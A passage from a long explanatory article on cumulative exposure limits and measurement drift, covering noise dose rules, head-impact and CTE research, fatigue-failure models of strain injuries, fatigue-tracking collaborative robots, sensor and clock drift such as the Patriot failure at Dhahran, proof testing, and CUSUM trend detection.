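Sound energy doubles with every 3 dB, so NIOSH's 3 dB rule counts equal amounts of energy as equal doses. The 5 dB rate is more lenient on short, loud noise. It allows 15 minutes at 115 dBA, while the 3 dB rule allows 28 seconds. Those 15 minutes carry about ten times as much energy as eight hours at 90 dBA, but the 5 dB rate counts each exposure as a 100% dose.

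OSHA knew about the energy relationship but chose 5 dB to account for the time workers spend away from the noise during the day. The ear recovers a little in quiet periods, so the idea had some basis, but the formula contains no term for breaks. A worker who stands next to a machine for four hours without a pause gets the same allowance as one who walks away every ten minutes. NIOSH also recommended 5 dB in 1972, based on limited data, and dropped that recommendation in 1998.

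Workers can lose hearing even if their exposure stays within either budget. NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998) puts the excess risk of hearing loss after 40 years of work at 8% for 85 dBA and 25% for 90 dBA, the federal limit. Excess risk is the share of workers who lose a material amount of hearing, beyond those who would have lost it anyway.

The noise count resets to zero every morning, but unlike OceanGate's reset between dives, this one is based on data. The limits come from studying people who had similar exposure each day for years, so they already account for the length of a career. Forty years at 250 days a year is 10,000 working days, and the rule limits the lifetime dose by limiting each day's dose. The drawback, as with a memoryless guard with a low threshold, is that someone with a noisy summer job gets the same daily limit as someone who has worked beside the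 machine for thirty years.

Sudden noise needs its own limits because one explosion can damage an ear even if the rest of the day is quiet. The OSHA standard has a ceiling of 115 dBA for steady noise and advises against impacts with a peak above 140 dB. The energy rule also fits hammering less well than steady noise. In Swedish records of more than 81,000 construction workers, those exposed to hammering and similar impacts had lost more hearing than others with the same average sound energy. Studies in drop forges, where heavy hammers shape hot metal, have had conflicting results on whether the rule holds.

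### A cut-off inside the dose meter

OSHA has its inspectors calculate two noise doses. The 55% in the table is the dose for hearing conservation, which includes all sound from 80 dBA upwards. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), once a worker's dose reaches 50%, the employer must run a hearing conservation programme, including training, hearing protectors and regular hearing tests.

The other count is for the legal exposure limit. Exceeding that limit creates a stronger duty, which is to reduce the exposure itself where feasible by quietening the machine or moving people around. For this count, the dosimeter excludes all sound below 90 dBA. OSHA calls that level a threshold, but it only determines which noise is included in the total and does not trigger any action.

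In the example, the cut-off removes the four hours at 85 dBA and the two hours at 88. Only the half hour at 94 remains, and the dose falls from 55% to 11%. In a more extreme case from OSHAcademy, a safety-training provider, eight hours at 89 dBA is 87% of the allowed dose by the formula, but a meter with the 90 dBA cut-off reads 0%. Under the NIOSH rule, the dose would be about 250%. At 90 dBA, one decibel louder, the legal dose jumps from 0% to 100%.

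A meter that keeps a running total can therefore miss small exposures, as a reactive guard does, because it applies its cut-off before adding them up. The 8% excess risk at 85 dBA suggests that sound below a 90 dBA cut-off can still damage the ear, whereas loads below the fatigue limit do not damage a clean steel bar.

The cut-off dates from the 1969 rule. When OSHA added the hearing conservation programme in the 1980s, it lowered the cut-off to 80 dBA for that programme but left it unchanged for the exposure limit. Many current dosimeters can calculate the dose with both cut-offs at once from one microphone, so equipment is no longer a reason to keep the higher one.

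Inspectors also allow for an error of 2 dB in the meter, so they treat the legal limit as exceeded only above a dose of 132% and enforce the requirement for a conservation programme only from 66%. The worker in the example has a dose of 55%, so the employer must provide a programme, but an inspector would not enforce that requirement.

### Blows to the head

Contact sports have mostly taken players off the field only if they show symptoms of concussion after a hit. This protects a player from a second blow to an injured brain, but it may do little against chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a degenerative brain disease in which a protein called tau builds up around small blood vessels. Pathologists can diagnose CTE with certainty only after death.

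Daneshvar, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging football accelerometer data to quantify associations between repetitive head impacts*, compared several ways of measuring a player's exposure to head impacts. They studied the donated brains of 631 men who had played American football for an average of 12.5 years. Pathologists who did not know the players' histories found chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE) in 451 of the brains.

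Nobody had measured the blows these men took, so the researchers estimated them. From published helmet-sensor studies, they calculated the average number and strength of hits per season for each position and level of play, then applied those averages to each donor's career. Relatives reported the number of concussions. For each measure, the researchers used a statistical model, adjusted for age at death, to estimate how the odds of having CTE rose with exposure.

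| Measure of exposure | Change in the odds of CTE | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Reported concussions | none detected | not reported |
| Years of play | +15% per year | 72% |
| Estimated number of hits | +21% per 1,000 hits | 70% |
| Total linear acceleration | +20% per 10,000 *g* | 76% |
| Total rotational acceleration | +22% per 1,000,000 rad/s² | 76% |

The last column shows how often the model would give the higher risk to the right man if shown one donor with CTE and one without. Guessing would score 50%. (One *g* is the acceleration of a falling object, and rad/s² measures how abruptly the head starts to turn.)

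The number of hits predicted CTE no better than the number of years played. The total clearly predicted it better than years did only when each hit was weighted in proportion to its strength. The increases in odds compound, so a man whose career total was 60,000 *g* higher than another's had about three times the odds of CTE. That difference in career totals is roughly the gap between the average donor with severe CTE and the average donor without it.

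The result for concussions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the counts came from relatives, often decades later and under changing definitions of concussion. Their reports ranged from 0 to 5,000 per player. Daneshvar and colleagues acknowledge that such a noisy measure could hide a real effect.

Total force may also be a proxy for the level a man reached and the length of his career. Two-thirds of the donors with severe CTE had played professionally, compared with 18% of those without the disease. Professional leagues had not released their helmet data, so the researchers assigned professionals the same hits as college players, and the estimated totals depend heavily on level and career length. The donors were also not a random sample of players, so the 71% with CTE is not an estimate of how common it is. The comparison between measures is more reliable than any single number in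 the table, but it does not set a limit on total exposure.

Helmet studies also use a cut-off, generally leaving out impacts below 10 to 15 *g* to avoid counting a helmet shifting on the head as an impact. Daneshvar and colleagues point out that no evidence shows that this is the right level for CTE. These totals therefore leave out lighter knocks, even if hundreds of them in a season matter.

Football associations, including those in England and Wales, now advise at most ten high-force headers a week in training, according to *Investigation of Head Kinematics and Brain Strain Response During Soccer Heading*. Coaches can apply this limit without sensors. However, it doesn't account for the headers' combined force, and it excludes matches and gentler headers. It is probably best seen as an easy way to reduce exposure while the safe amount is unknown.

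### Strain injuries as fatigue failure

Musculoskeletal disorders are injuries of muscles, tendons, joints and nerves, such as carpal tunnel syndrome, tennis elbow and much back pain. They make up about a third of all workplace injuries and illnesses in the United States (Gallagher and Schall, 2016, *Musculoskeletal disorders as a fatigue failure process*). Safety researchers have long known that forceful work and repetitive work both raise the risk, but major reviews treated the two as separate factors.

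If tendons and discs fail as metal does, repetition should be much more dangerous when the force is high. On a metal part's stress-life curve, a thousand extra cycles hardly matter at low stress but can use up the part's whole life at high stress. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other.

Gallagher and Heberger (2012), in *Examining the Interaction of Force and Repetition on Musculoskeletal Disorder Risk*, searched for studies of workers that could test whether force and repetition interact. They found twelve, and ten showed evidence of an interaction. More repetition typically raised the risk slightly or moderately in jobs that needed little force, but steeply in forceful jobs. The pattern appeared for disorders of the wrist, elbow, hand and lower back.

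Studies of workers cannot rule out other differences between the jobs. In *The interaction of force and repetition on musculoskeletal and neural tissue responses*, Barbe, Gallagher and colleagues (2013) tested the idea on rats that reached for and gripped a handle. They assigned each rat to one of four combinations of low or high force and low or high repetition. Damage to tendons and cartilage and changes in bone volume followed the same pattern.

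There is also direct evidence from tissue in the laboratory. Tendons, ligaments, cartilage and sections of spine all break after repeated loads well below their strength, and the number of cycles they survive falls steeply as the load rises. Gallagher and Schall illustrate what this means for a tendon with a made-up working day:

| Load, as a share of the tendon's strength | Cycles in the day | Cycles to failure | Share of life used |
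|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 1,000 | 0.015 |
| 50% | 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 40% | 700 | 100,000 | 0.007 |
| Total | 815 | | 0.032 |

An observer who counted movements would worry about the 700 light ones. The 15 heaviest do more than twice as much damage.

Some ergonomic standards use a duration cut-off that can miss short, forceful tasks. According to *Criteria for Assessing Exposure to Biomechanical Risk Factors*, the international standard ISO 11228-3 treats repetition as negligible if the repetitive task lasts less than an hour a day or five hours a week. That is sensible for light work, but 15 hard pulls take only a few minutes and would fall below the cut-off.

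### LiFFT and DUET

In 2017 Gallagher and colleagues used this argument to build the Lifting Fatigue Failure Tool (LiFFT), which gives a single damage score for a day's lifting. For each kind of lift, the user enters the weight, the greatest horizontal distance between the load and the lower back, and the number of lifts the worker does in a day.

The tool first calculates the load's turning effect on the spine. A 10 kg box held half a metre away has the same turning effect as a 20 kg box held a quarter of a metre away. From the turning effect, the tool estimates the stress on the lower spine and looks up how many loading cycles at that stress a spine would survive. It then uses Miner's rule to add up the damage from all the day's lifts.

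The curve comes from machines that repeatedly squeezed sections of spine from dead donors. Nail-Ulloa, Zabala and colleagues (2025), in *A fatigue failure framework for the assessment of highly variable low back*, loading, give it as

*N* = 1,099,098 × e^(−0.122 × *s*)

where *N* is the number of cycles to failure and *s* is the load as a percentage of the spine's strength. A spine would last about 28,300 cycles at 30% of its strength and 2,470 at 50%. Every ten percentage points divide its life by 3.4.

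A warehouse worker might do 500 lifts at 30% and 50 lifts at 50% in a day. The light lifts contribute 500/28,300, or 0.018, and the heavy ones 50/2,470, or 0.020, so the day's score is 0.038. Removing the 50 heavy lifts would help slightly more than removing all 500 light ones.

The Distal Upper Extremity Tool (DUET) followed in 2018 and does the same for the hand, wrist and elbow. The force in a finger tendon is hard to measure at work, so the user rates the effort of each exertion from 0 to 10 and enters the number of repetitions.

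Gallagher and colleagues validated both tools on existing records from other projects. LiFFT's score explained 92% of the deviance, a measure of statistical misfit, in low back disorders in one set of industrial jobs. In data from a US car manufacturer, it explained between 72% and 95%, depending on the back problem. Higher DUET scores were associated with more hand and arm complaints among car workers, even after adjustment for age, sex and body mass. Gallagher and Barbe (2021), in *The impaired healing hypothesis*, report that higher damage scores are associated with more injuries for these two tools and a similar one for the shoulder.

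That is good evidence that the scores can separate safer jobs from more dangerous ones, but weaker evidence that damage accumulates exactly as the formula predicts, because almost any score that increases with force and repetition would show some link. Data from a single point in time also miss workers who were hurt and left. Gallagher helped develop and test all three tools, so a prospective trial by an independent group would be very useful.

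A lift's LiFFT score is calculated from its worst posture, which leaves out the rest of the movement. To include the whole movement, Nail-Ulloa and colleagues put motion sensors on eight car workers at their normal jobs. They calculated the load on the lower spine throughout each work cycle, separated it into load cycles by rainflow counting, and added up the damage. Higher totals were associated with more back pain (odds ratio 2.16, 95% confidence interval 1.30 to 3.57). The 108 recordings came from only eight people, which is too few to show much about workers in general.

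The calculation also assumed that everyone, including the two women, had the average spinal strength of a 35-year-old man. For someone whose spine is 20% weaker, a load calculated as 40% of capacity is really 50%, and it does 3.4 times the estimated damage. It would be impractical for an employer to test each worker's spinal strength.

### What healing does to the sum

Taken literally, these scores predict failure far too early. A spine that uses up 0.038 of its life every working day should fail after 26 working days, but most warehouse workers last much longer. The same problem arises with walking. Gallagher and Barbe cite laboratory tests in which a tendon that lifts the toes, loaded to a fifth of its breaking strength, lasted about 300,000 cycles, or roughly four months of walking.

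They see three possible reasons. The loads in the body may be smaller than researchers think, living tissue may be stronger than the laboratory samples, or the body may repair damage as it occurs. They find little evidence for the first two and consider repair the likely explanation, though they admit that little is known about how fast it happens.

Repair changes what the total means. In the simplest version, the body removes a fixed amount *r* each day while the work adds *d*, and the damage cannot fall below zero:

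new damage = old damage + *d* − *r*

If the day's damage *d* is smaller than the daily repair *r*, no damage accumulates, however many years the job lasts. If *d* is larger, the difference accumulates. Healing creates something like a fatigue limit, but one that applies to the day's total instead of a single load. A fixed daily limit is therefore the right kind of protection, provided that someone knows *r*.

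The outcome depends heavily on the repair rate. Suppose the warehouse worker's back repairs 0.040 a day, a made-up figure. The daily damage of 0.038 then never accumulates. If healing takes 40% longer, repair drops to 0.0286 a day. The same lifts now leave 0.0094 unrepaired each day, and the total reaches 1 after 106 working days.

A slowdown of that size is realistic. Gallagher and Barbe describe an experiment where eleven students each received two identical small wounds in the roof of the mouth, one during the holidays and one before exams. The exam wound took 40% longer to heal. In another study, people caring for a relative under stressful conditions took 48 days to heal, compared with 39 for the comparison group. Age and obesity also slow healing. Both studies looked at wounds in the skin or mouth, though, and tendons may respond differently.

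Repair may also be proportional to the damage, with the body mending, for example, 5% of it each day. The total then levels off where daily repair equals new daily damage. For the warehouse worker that is 0.038/0.05, or 0.76, which is under the limit. If healing took 40% longer, the total would level off at 1.06, and the worker would cross the limit after about 77 days. Fixed and proportional repair are both consistent with the fact that most workers do not collapse in their first month, but a weekend of rest removes the same amount of damage from everyone if repair is fixed, and more from those with the most damage if it is proportional.

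Either way, timing now matters. A thousand lifts have the same Miner sum whether a worker does them in one week or over a year, but the year allows many more nights to recover. The guard can still summarize past exposure in one number if it also has a clock and reduces the number as time passes.

Even subtracting some repair at the end of each day may be too simple. While the body clears out damaged tissue, it leaves a small notch that concentrates stress, and the spot is weaker until the notch fills in. A load during that period does more harm than the same load a month later. The damage counted for each lift would then depend on how damaged the tissue already is, as it does for a cracked part.

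The 5 dB noise rule works poorly for the same reason. It builds an allowance for recovery into everyone's noise dose, although recovery depends on how long the quiet lasts. LiFFT and DUET leave recovery out, so they are useful for comparing two jobs but not for predicting when a particular person will be hurt.

### Robots that track a worker's fatigue

A robot that works beside people could in principle keep such a total, since it already measures force, but its safety limits do not require one. The contact limits, first published in ISO/TS 15066 and part of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 since 2025, apply to each contact separately. They also concern the robot bumping into or squeezing a person, so they do not address the strain on a worker who spends the day holding a heavy part in place for the robot and may never touch the robot itself.

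Some research controllers do track that effort. In an early example from 2018, Luka Peternel and colleagues had a person and a robot arm work together on sawing and polishing. Electrodes on the skin measured the person's muscle activity. At first the person led, and the robot followed and learned the movement. When the estimated fatigue passed a set level, the robot took over the heavy part of the task so the person could recover while still guiding the work.

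The controller stores fatigue as a number *V* between 0 (fresh) and 1 (exhausted). In simplified form, it updates the number by two rules:

d*V*/d*t* = (1 − *V*) × *A*/*C* while the muscle is working

d*V*/d*t* = −*r* × *V* while it is resting

*A* is the muscle's activity as a fraction of its maximum, *C* describes the person's endurance, and *r* is the speed of recovery. If *C* is 100 seconds, fatigue reaches 0.5 after 139 seconds at half of maximum activity and after 277 seconds at a quarter. The robot's threshold therefore applies to a running total of recent effort minus recovery.

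In both tasks, the person's muscles worked less after the robot took over, and the estimated fatigue fell. This showed that the control loop works, but showing that it prevents injuries would require months of ordinary work and a comparison group.

Later experiments extended the idea. In 2019 Marta Lorenzini and colleagues modelled how load accumulates on joints throughout the body when someone works with a light tool, work in which no single moment looks risky. In 2022 Costanza Messeri and colleagues used a controller that assigned the next task to the person or the robot based on estimated fatigue. These were also laboratory studies of short-term fatigue.

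Muscle fatigue and tissue damage differ, so a controller that manages one could miss the other. In Peternel's model, doubling the effort halves the time to a given level of fatigue. On the spine curve, doubling the load from 30% to 60% of strength cuts the number of cycles to failure by a factor of 39. The controller would therefore greatly underestimate the damage from short, hard exertions if it were used to protect tendons or discs.

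Muscles and tendons also recover at different rates. Muscles regain much of their strength in minutes, while a damaged tendon may need weeks. If *r* is 0.01 per second, *V* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in under three minutes. The worker could then go through about a hundred cycles of work and rest in an eight-hour shift without passing the robot's limit, while the strain from every cycle accumulated in the tendon. A second running total, which rises more steeply with effort and falls much more slowly during rest, could use the same muscle readings. Someone would first have to measure how fast a tendon repairs itself while in use.

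## Sensor and clock drift: when the guard's own measurement moves

Every limit and running total described so far depends on a measurement, and measuring instruments change with age. Seals leak, lamps dim, and small rounding errors accumulate in clocks. A sensor that has drifted by one per cent still gives plausible readings, so the drift can go unnoticed for a long time.

### A fixed limit on a moving reading

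At time *t*, the reading is the true value plus an error *e*:

reading(*t*) = true value(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

A reactive guard acts when the reading passes its trigger threshold *θ*, which happens when the true value passes *θ* − *e*(*t*). The real limit therefore changes whenever the error *e*(*t*) does. If a pressure guard has a threshold of 10 bar and its sensor reads a further 0.1 bar too low each month, after two years the guard will act only at 12.4 bar. An inspector who checks the setting will still find 10 bar.

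An instrument's readings can be wrong by a constant amount, called an offset. It can also lose sensitivity, so that it registers only part of any change, or its timing can be off. The table shows how each fault affects the 10 bar guard.

| Error | True pressure when the guard acts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 1 bar too high | 9 bar | False alarms |
| Reads 1 bar too low | 11 bar | Silence from 10 to 11 bar |
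| Registers only 80% of the pressure | 12.5 bar | Silence from 10 to 12.5 bar |
| Reads 5 seconds late, pressure rising 0.2 bar a second | 11 bar | Late alarm |

A guard on a lower limit, such as a low-water alarm, gives false alarms when its readings are too low and fails to sound when it should if they are too high. A delay in the readings makes either kind of guard respond late, but only while the true value is changing.

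False alarms are a nuisance, so when drift causes them, somebody usually calls a technician. Drift that suppresses real alarms is harder to notice because the silence looks just like a quiet day. The drift that remains in a plant for years is therefore probably more dangerous than the drift its instruments started with.

Drift affects a running total even more than a threshold on single readings, because the total accumulates the error in every reading. If a sensor reads 0.01 units lower with each event, the hundredth reading is only 1 unit too low, but the total is already about 50 units too low.

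### A leak that caused all three errors

In the late 1980s, American nuclear plants had trouble with pressure transmitters made by Rosemount. Each had a sealed sensing module filled with oil, and in some the oil slowly leaked past a glass-to-metal seal. By the time the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Loss of Fill-oil in Transmitters Manufactured by Rosemount* (1990), it knew of about 91 confirmed failures and suspected there were more.

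The earliest symptom in service was "a sustained drift". In calibration tests, a leaking transmitter could also show a shifted zero, a changed span (the output over its full range), a slow response, or an inability to cover the whole range. The oil loss was sometimes hard to detect while the plant was running, and nobody could confirm it by eye without destructively disassembling the module.

A check at zero pressure can miss much of this, because a transmitter that registers only 80% of the pressure still reads zero when there is none. Technicians therefore apply several known pressures across the range, and they have to check both the value the output settles at and how quickly it settles.

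### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never engaged the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to the battery's timekeeping.

When the Patriot's radar found an object that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. It then processed only a small region of the sky, called the range gate, around that point. An object inside the range gate counted as a confirmed Scud.

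The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and this count was exact. The error came from converting the count to seconds, which meant multiplying by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is a fraction that never ends, as one third is in decimal, and the computer had only 24 bits to store it. According to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, cutting off the remaining digits lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

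100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated how far the range gate had moved after different running times.

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

The Patriot lost its target once the range gate had shifted by half its size, which took about 20 hours. At Dhahran the gate had shifted five times that far.

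A Scud travelling at the speed implied by these figures, about 2,000 metres a second, covers a fifth of a millimetre in the time lost per tick. No sensible tolerance on a single tick would have caught that. An hour-long test would have shown a 7-metre shift in a range gate roughly 275 metres across, with the missile still near the middle. The Army had designed the Patriot to run for only a few hours in one place before moving on, but in the Gulf it stood in fixed positions and ran for days.

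The rounding error alone doesn't explain the failure, though. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the computer converts both times in the same slightly wrong way, almost all of the error cancels. Over ten seconds, the remaining error would move the predicted position by about two centimetres. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains why the error didn't cancel. When programmers adapted the system for fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate conversion routine, but they didn't insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was then subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole 0.34-second error, much more than if it had used the old routine for both times.

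On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate of 2.5% an hour, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, but according to GAO, Army officials did not calculate this. They assumed that nobody else ran the system for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

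Until then, a rule to restart the batteries every few hours would have been enough to keep the range gate close to its target. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, which removed the error itself. When OceanGate reset its count of acoustic hits, by contrast, it erased the record but left the damage in the hull. Regular restarts might not have saved the barracks, since, as Skeel notes, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

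### Testing for silent faults

The ordinary remedy for silence is to test the guard at fixed intervals. Suppose a sensor develops dangerous faults that nobody sees at a rate *λ* per hour, and a technician tests it every *τ* hours and repairs whatever is wrong. The chance of a fault during one interval is about *λτ*. A fault is as likely to start early in the interval as late, so on average it is present for half of it. At a random moment, the chance that a silent fault is present is therefore about

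*λτ* / 2

With two faults per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the formula gives 0.0175/2, or about 0.9%. Testing monthly would reduce this to about 0.07%. HSE, the British safety regulator, gives the same formula in its *Partial Proof Testing Example* for guards that have to act no more than about once a year.

At that fault rate, an operator learns very little from experience. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, calculate that an operator testing a sensor once a year would run about 56 tests before finding a fault. A site with 25 such sensors would find a fault roughly every two years.

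The formula assumes that the test finds every fault, which Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call "overly optimistic" for many applications. A realistic test may mean upsetting the process on purpose, which can be impractical or dangerous. The trade article *Understanding SIL, Cpt and PFDavg* gives the example of a test that finds only 70% of the silent faults. The other 30% stay in place until somebody replaces the equipment. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), from the Japanese instrument maker, adds a second term for them, with the equipment's lifetime in place of the test interval. For a ten-year life, the average chance of a silent fault rises from 0.9% to about 3%:

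½ × 0.7 × 0.0175 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.175 ≈ 0.032

More frequent tests barely help with this, because they shrink only the first term, which is already the smaller one.

The formula also treats a fault as either present or absent and occurring at a constant rate, but drift is gradual. In the Rosemount transmitters it also depended on the pressure and the time in service, so the chance of failure varied from year to year. Recording how far the instrument has moved is more useful for drift. A technician writes down the reading before any adjustment (the "as-found" value) and after it (the "as-left" value). The drift over one interval is the current as-found value minus the previous as-left value, as a share of the instrument's range.

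*A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* (Coble, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of a transmitter that went from 0.994 to 0.992 volts in eighteen months. On its range of 0.793 volts, that is a drift of −0.25%, well within tolerance. A plant that checks only the tolerance will pass it every time. If the plant keeps the earlier values, it can also see whether the drift always goes in the same direction.

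Engineers leave room for some drift when they choose the threshold. Hashemian's *On-Line Testing of Calibration of Process Instrumentation Channels in Nuclear Power Plants* describes how a plant sets its trip point inside the true safety limit to allow for measurement errors. This works as long as the drift between tests stays within the allowance. A larger allowance brings the trip point closer to normal operation, so the plant has more unnecessary shutdowns.

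More frequent testing can also do harm. Coble and colleagues report that more than 90% of nuclear plant transmitters are still within tolerance after a fuel cycle, typically about two years. Calibrating a healthy instrument can damage it with a pressure surge, trap air in its line, or leave a valve in the wrong position. But a transmitter that goes out of tolerance just after a test may stay that way until the next one. Operators at the British reactor Sizewell B, who monitor its sensors continuously, have found that some stay within tolerance for eight years or longer.

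### Comparing sensors with each other

Continuous monitoring needs a reference to compare a sensor with. Hashemian shows that one sensor's output can stay flat either because nothing is changing or because the process is rising while the sensor drifts down at the same rate. The usual solution is to install several sensors and compare each with their average.

Comparing each sensor with the group's average works well when only one drifts, but the faulty reading also shifts the average. If the true pressure is 100 bar and three sensors read 97, 100 and 100, their average is 99. The first sensor is 2 bar below the average and the other two are 1 bar above it, so the healthy sensors seem to have drifted too. Hashemian produced this effect in a laboratory with three flow transmitters, and it disappeared once the faulty one was left out of the average.

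If all three sensors drift to 97, their readings still match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the drift. That was the main worry about the Rosemount transmitters, since a plant might have the same model, with the same weak seal, in every supposedly independent channel. The NRC's *Loss of Fill-Oil in Rosemount Transmitters* describes the possible result as a loss of automatic reactor protection. Plants replaced the transmitters or watched them more closely, and failures from oil loss fell significantly.

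Shared faults greatly reduce the benefit of a second sensor, but don't eliminate it. Suppose two sensors each have the earlier fault rate, either can trigger the guard, and yearly tests find every fault. If their faults were independent, the average chance that both have undetected faults at the same time would be about 0.01% by Yokogawa's formula. If one fault in ten affects both sensors, the chance is about 0.1%, and nearly all of it comes from those shared faults.

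Even a single drifting sensor can get past the comparison. *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025), from the American reactor builder Westinghouse, uses real data from four water-level transmitters in a steam generator, one of which had failed by drifting. Its readings moved towards the group's average, so it would have appeared to agree better with the others than before. This can happen because healthy instruments do not read exactly the same, and one that starts above the average passes through it as it drifts down.

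Westinghouse instead trains a statistical model of how the four readings normally relate, using data from a period when all the instruments were known to be in good order. The drifting transmitter's reading then departed clearly from the model's prediction. This is one failure, chosen by a company that provides the software, but the principle is sound because the model compares today's readings with a fixed record that the drifting sensor cannot change.

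If four level transmitters all drifted the way a real change in water level would move them, a fixed record of their readings would still not reveal the drift. One way to detect it is to compare the readings with a channel that technicians calibrate separately before and after each fuel cycle, which Hashemian includes among the possible references. Another is to compare different quantities, for example by checking whether the measured flow and temperature are consistent with the measured pressure. *Signal validation in nuclear power plants using redundant measurements* describes software that does this when most of the sensors for one quantity have failed together. This comparison helps only if the other sensors don't share the same weakness.

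### Sensors that recalibrate themselves

The carbon dioxide sensors that control office ventilation shine infrared light through the air and measure how much the gas absorbs. Their readings drift as the lamp ages. Technicians don't visit every office to recalibrate them, so many sensors correct themselves by treating the lowest reading in a given period as outdoor air.

BAPI, a maker of building sensors, describes one version. People are the main source of carbon dioxide indoors, so when a building stands empty for four to eight hours, the level tends to fall to the outdoor level of about 400 parts per million (ppm). The sensor stores its lowest reading from each 24-hour period for 14 days before making a correction. If these are around 430 ppm, the sensor has probably drifted up by 30 ppm, and it subtracts the difference.

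In an office that empties every night, this is a cheap and sensible way to deal with drift. Senseair, another manufacturer, advertises at least 15 years without any other calibration in normal indoor use, but the claim depends on what counts as normal. *The challenges of CO2 sensing*, from the manufacturer Belimo, warns that drift is harder to identify in places occupied around the clock, such as hospitals.

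Suppose the carbon dioxide level in a hospital ward never falls below 600 ppm because the ward is always occupied. An accurate sensor will recalibrate itself to read 600 as 400, subtracting 200 ppm from every later reading. Ventilation meant to speed up at 1,000 ppm will then speed up only at 1,200. Because people add carbon dioxide and do not remove it, the correction in a ward like this always makes the air look fresher than it is.

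A single reference point also cannot distinguish an offset from a change in sensitivity. A patent by Kouznetsov and Nelson corrects an offset by taking a difference and a change in sensitivity by taking a ratio. A sensor that reads 440 ppm in air of 400 ppm may read 40 ppm too high at every level or 10% too high at every level. At a true level of 1,000 ppm, the first fault gives a reading of 1,040 ppm and the second 1,100 ppm. Subtracting 40 ppm corrects both faults at 400 ppm, but at 1,000 ppm it leaves the second reading 60 ppm too high.

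### References that follow the data

Suppose the ventilation in an office wears out over a year, and the lowest CO2 level each night creeps up from 400 to 600 ppm. The sensor's readings would be the same if its lamp had aged and the air had stayed fresh. The correction removes the change in both cases, so it hides the real rise in CO2 that somebody needed to know about.

The same problem affects any alarm that compares a reading with recent ones. Suppose an alarm goes off when today's reading is more than 10 units above the average of the previous 14 days. If the reading rises by 1 unit a day, the average stays 7.5 units behind it, so the alarm never goes off. After a year the reading has risen by 365 units. With a fixed reference, the same alarm would have gone off on the eleventh day.

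This alarm limits the speed of the change, here to about 1.3 units a day, but not the total. A longer window lowers the permitted speed. With a 60-day window, the average lags a rise of one unit a day by 30.5 units, so the alarm catches any steady rise faster than about 0.33 units a day, but a slower rise never triggers it, however long it lasts. Cumulative-sum charts, which add up small departures from a target, detect slow change much better, but they also need a target that does not follow the readings.

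A fixed reference has the opposite weakness, because it also triggers alarms for harmless changes, such as the seasons or new equipment. Somebody then has to decide whether to update it, and if they update it after every alarm, it becomes a moving reference again. The safest choice is something that neither the sensor's ageing nor the hazard can affect, such as a bottle of test gas with a known concentration. Outdoor air nearly qualifies, but its carbon dioxide level is rising as well. The global average is now above 420 ppm, so a sensor still calibrated as if outdoor air were 400 ppm reads at least 20 ppm too low.

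## Detecting slow change: trend tests, false alarms and delay

A fixed reference lets us measure how far a reading has moved, but readings vary randomly even when nothing has changed. A tight limit around the reference causes frequent false alarms, while a wide one misses small, lasting changes. Trend tests reduce this problem by combining many readings, so that the random variation partly cancels out and a lasting change is easier to detect.

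### One reading at a time

The simplest chart for this job dates from the 1920s and the American engineer Walter Shewhart. It compares each reading with limits set three standard deviations above and below the reference. (The standard deviation, σ, measures typical scatter. On a bell curve about two-thirds of readings fall within one σ of the mean.)

A healthy reading falls outside the three-σ limits with a probability of 0.27%, so false alarms come on average once every 1/0.0027, or about 370, readings. Statisticians call this average wait the average run length. If the mean then rises by one σ, the upper limit is two σ away and each reading has a 2.28% chance of passing it. The average detection delay, the number of readings between the start of the change and the alarm, is then 1/0.0228, or about 44 readings.

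The chart checks each reading against two trigger thresholds. It ignores earlier readings, so 43 slightly high readings in a row do not count toward an alarm. Some engineers add a rule that seven consecutive readings on the same side of the reference also trigger an alarm. This catches small changes sooner, but a stable process produces such a run by chance about once every 127 readings.

### Adding up the excess

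If a single reading has standard deviation σ, the average of *n* independent readings has standard deviation σ/√*n*. For nine readings that is σ/3, so a shift of σ stands out as clearly as a shift of 3σ would in a single reading. But nobody knows which nine readings to average. If a machine has produced a thousand healthy readings and then nine shifted by σ, the average of all of them has moved by less than a hundredth of σ.

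The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution in 1954, the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. It first expresses each reading as a distance *y* from the reference, in units of σ, and then updates a single stored number:

*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *y*ₙ − *k*)

The alarm goes off when *C* exceeds a set value, *h*. The constant *k*, called the allowance, is the amount subtracted from each reading's excess before it is added to *C*. A second sum with the signs reversed detects downward changes.

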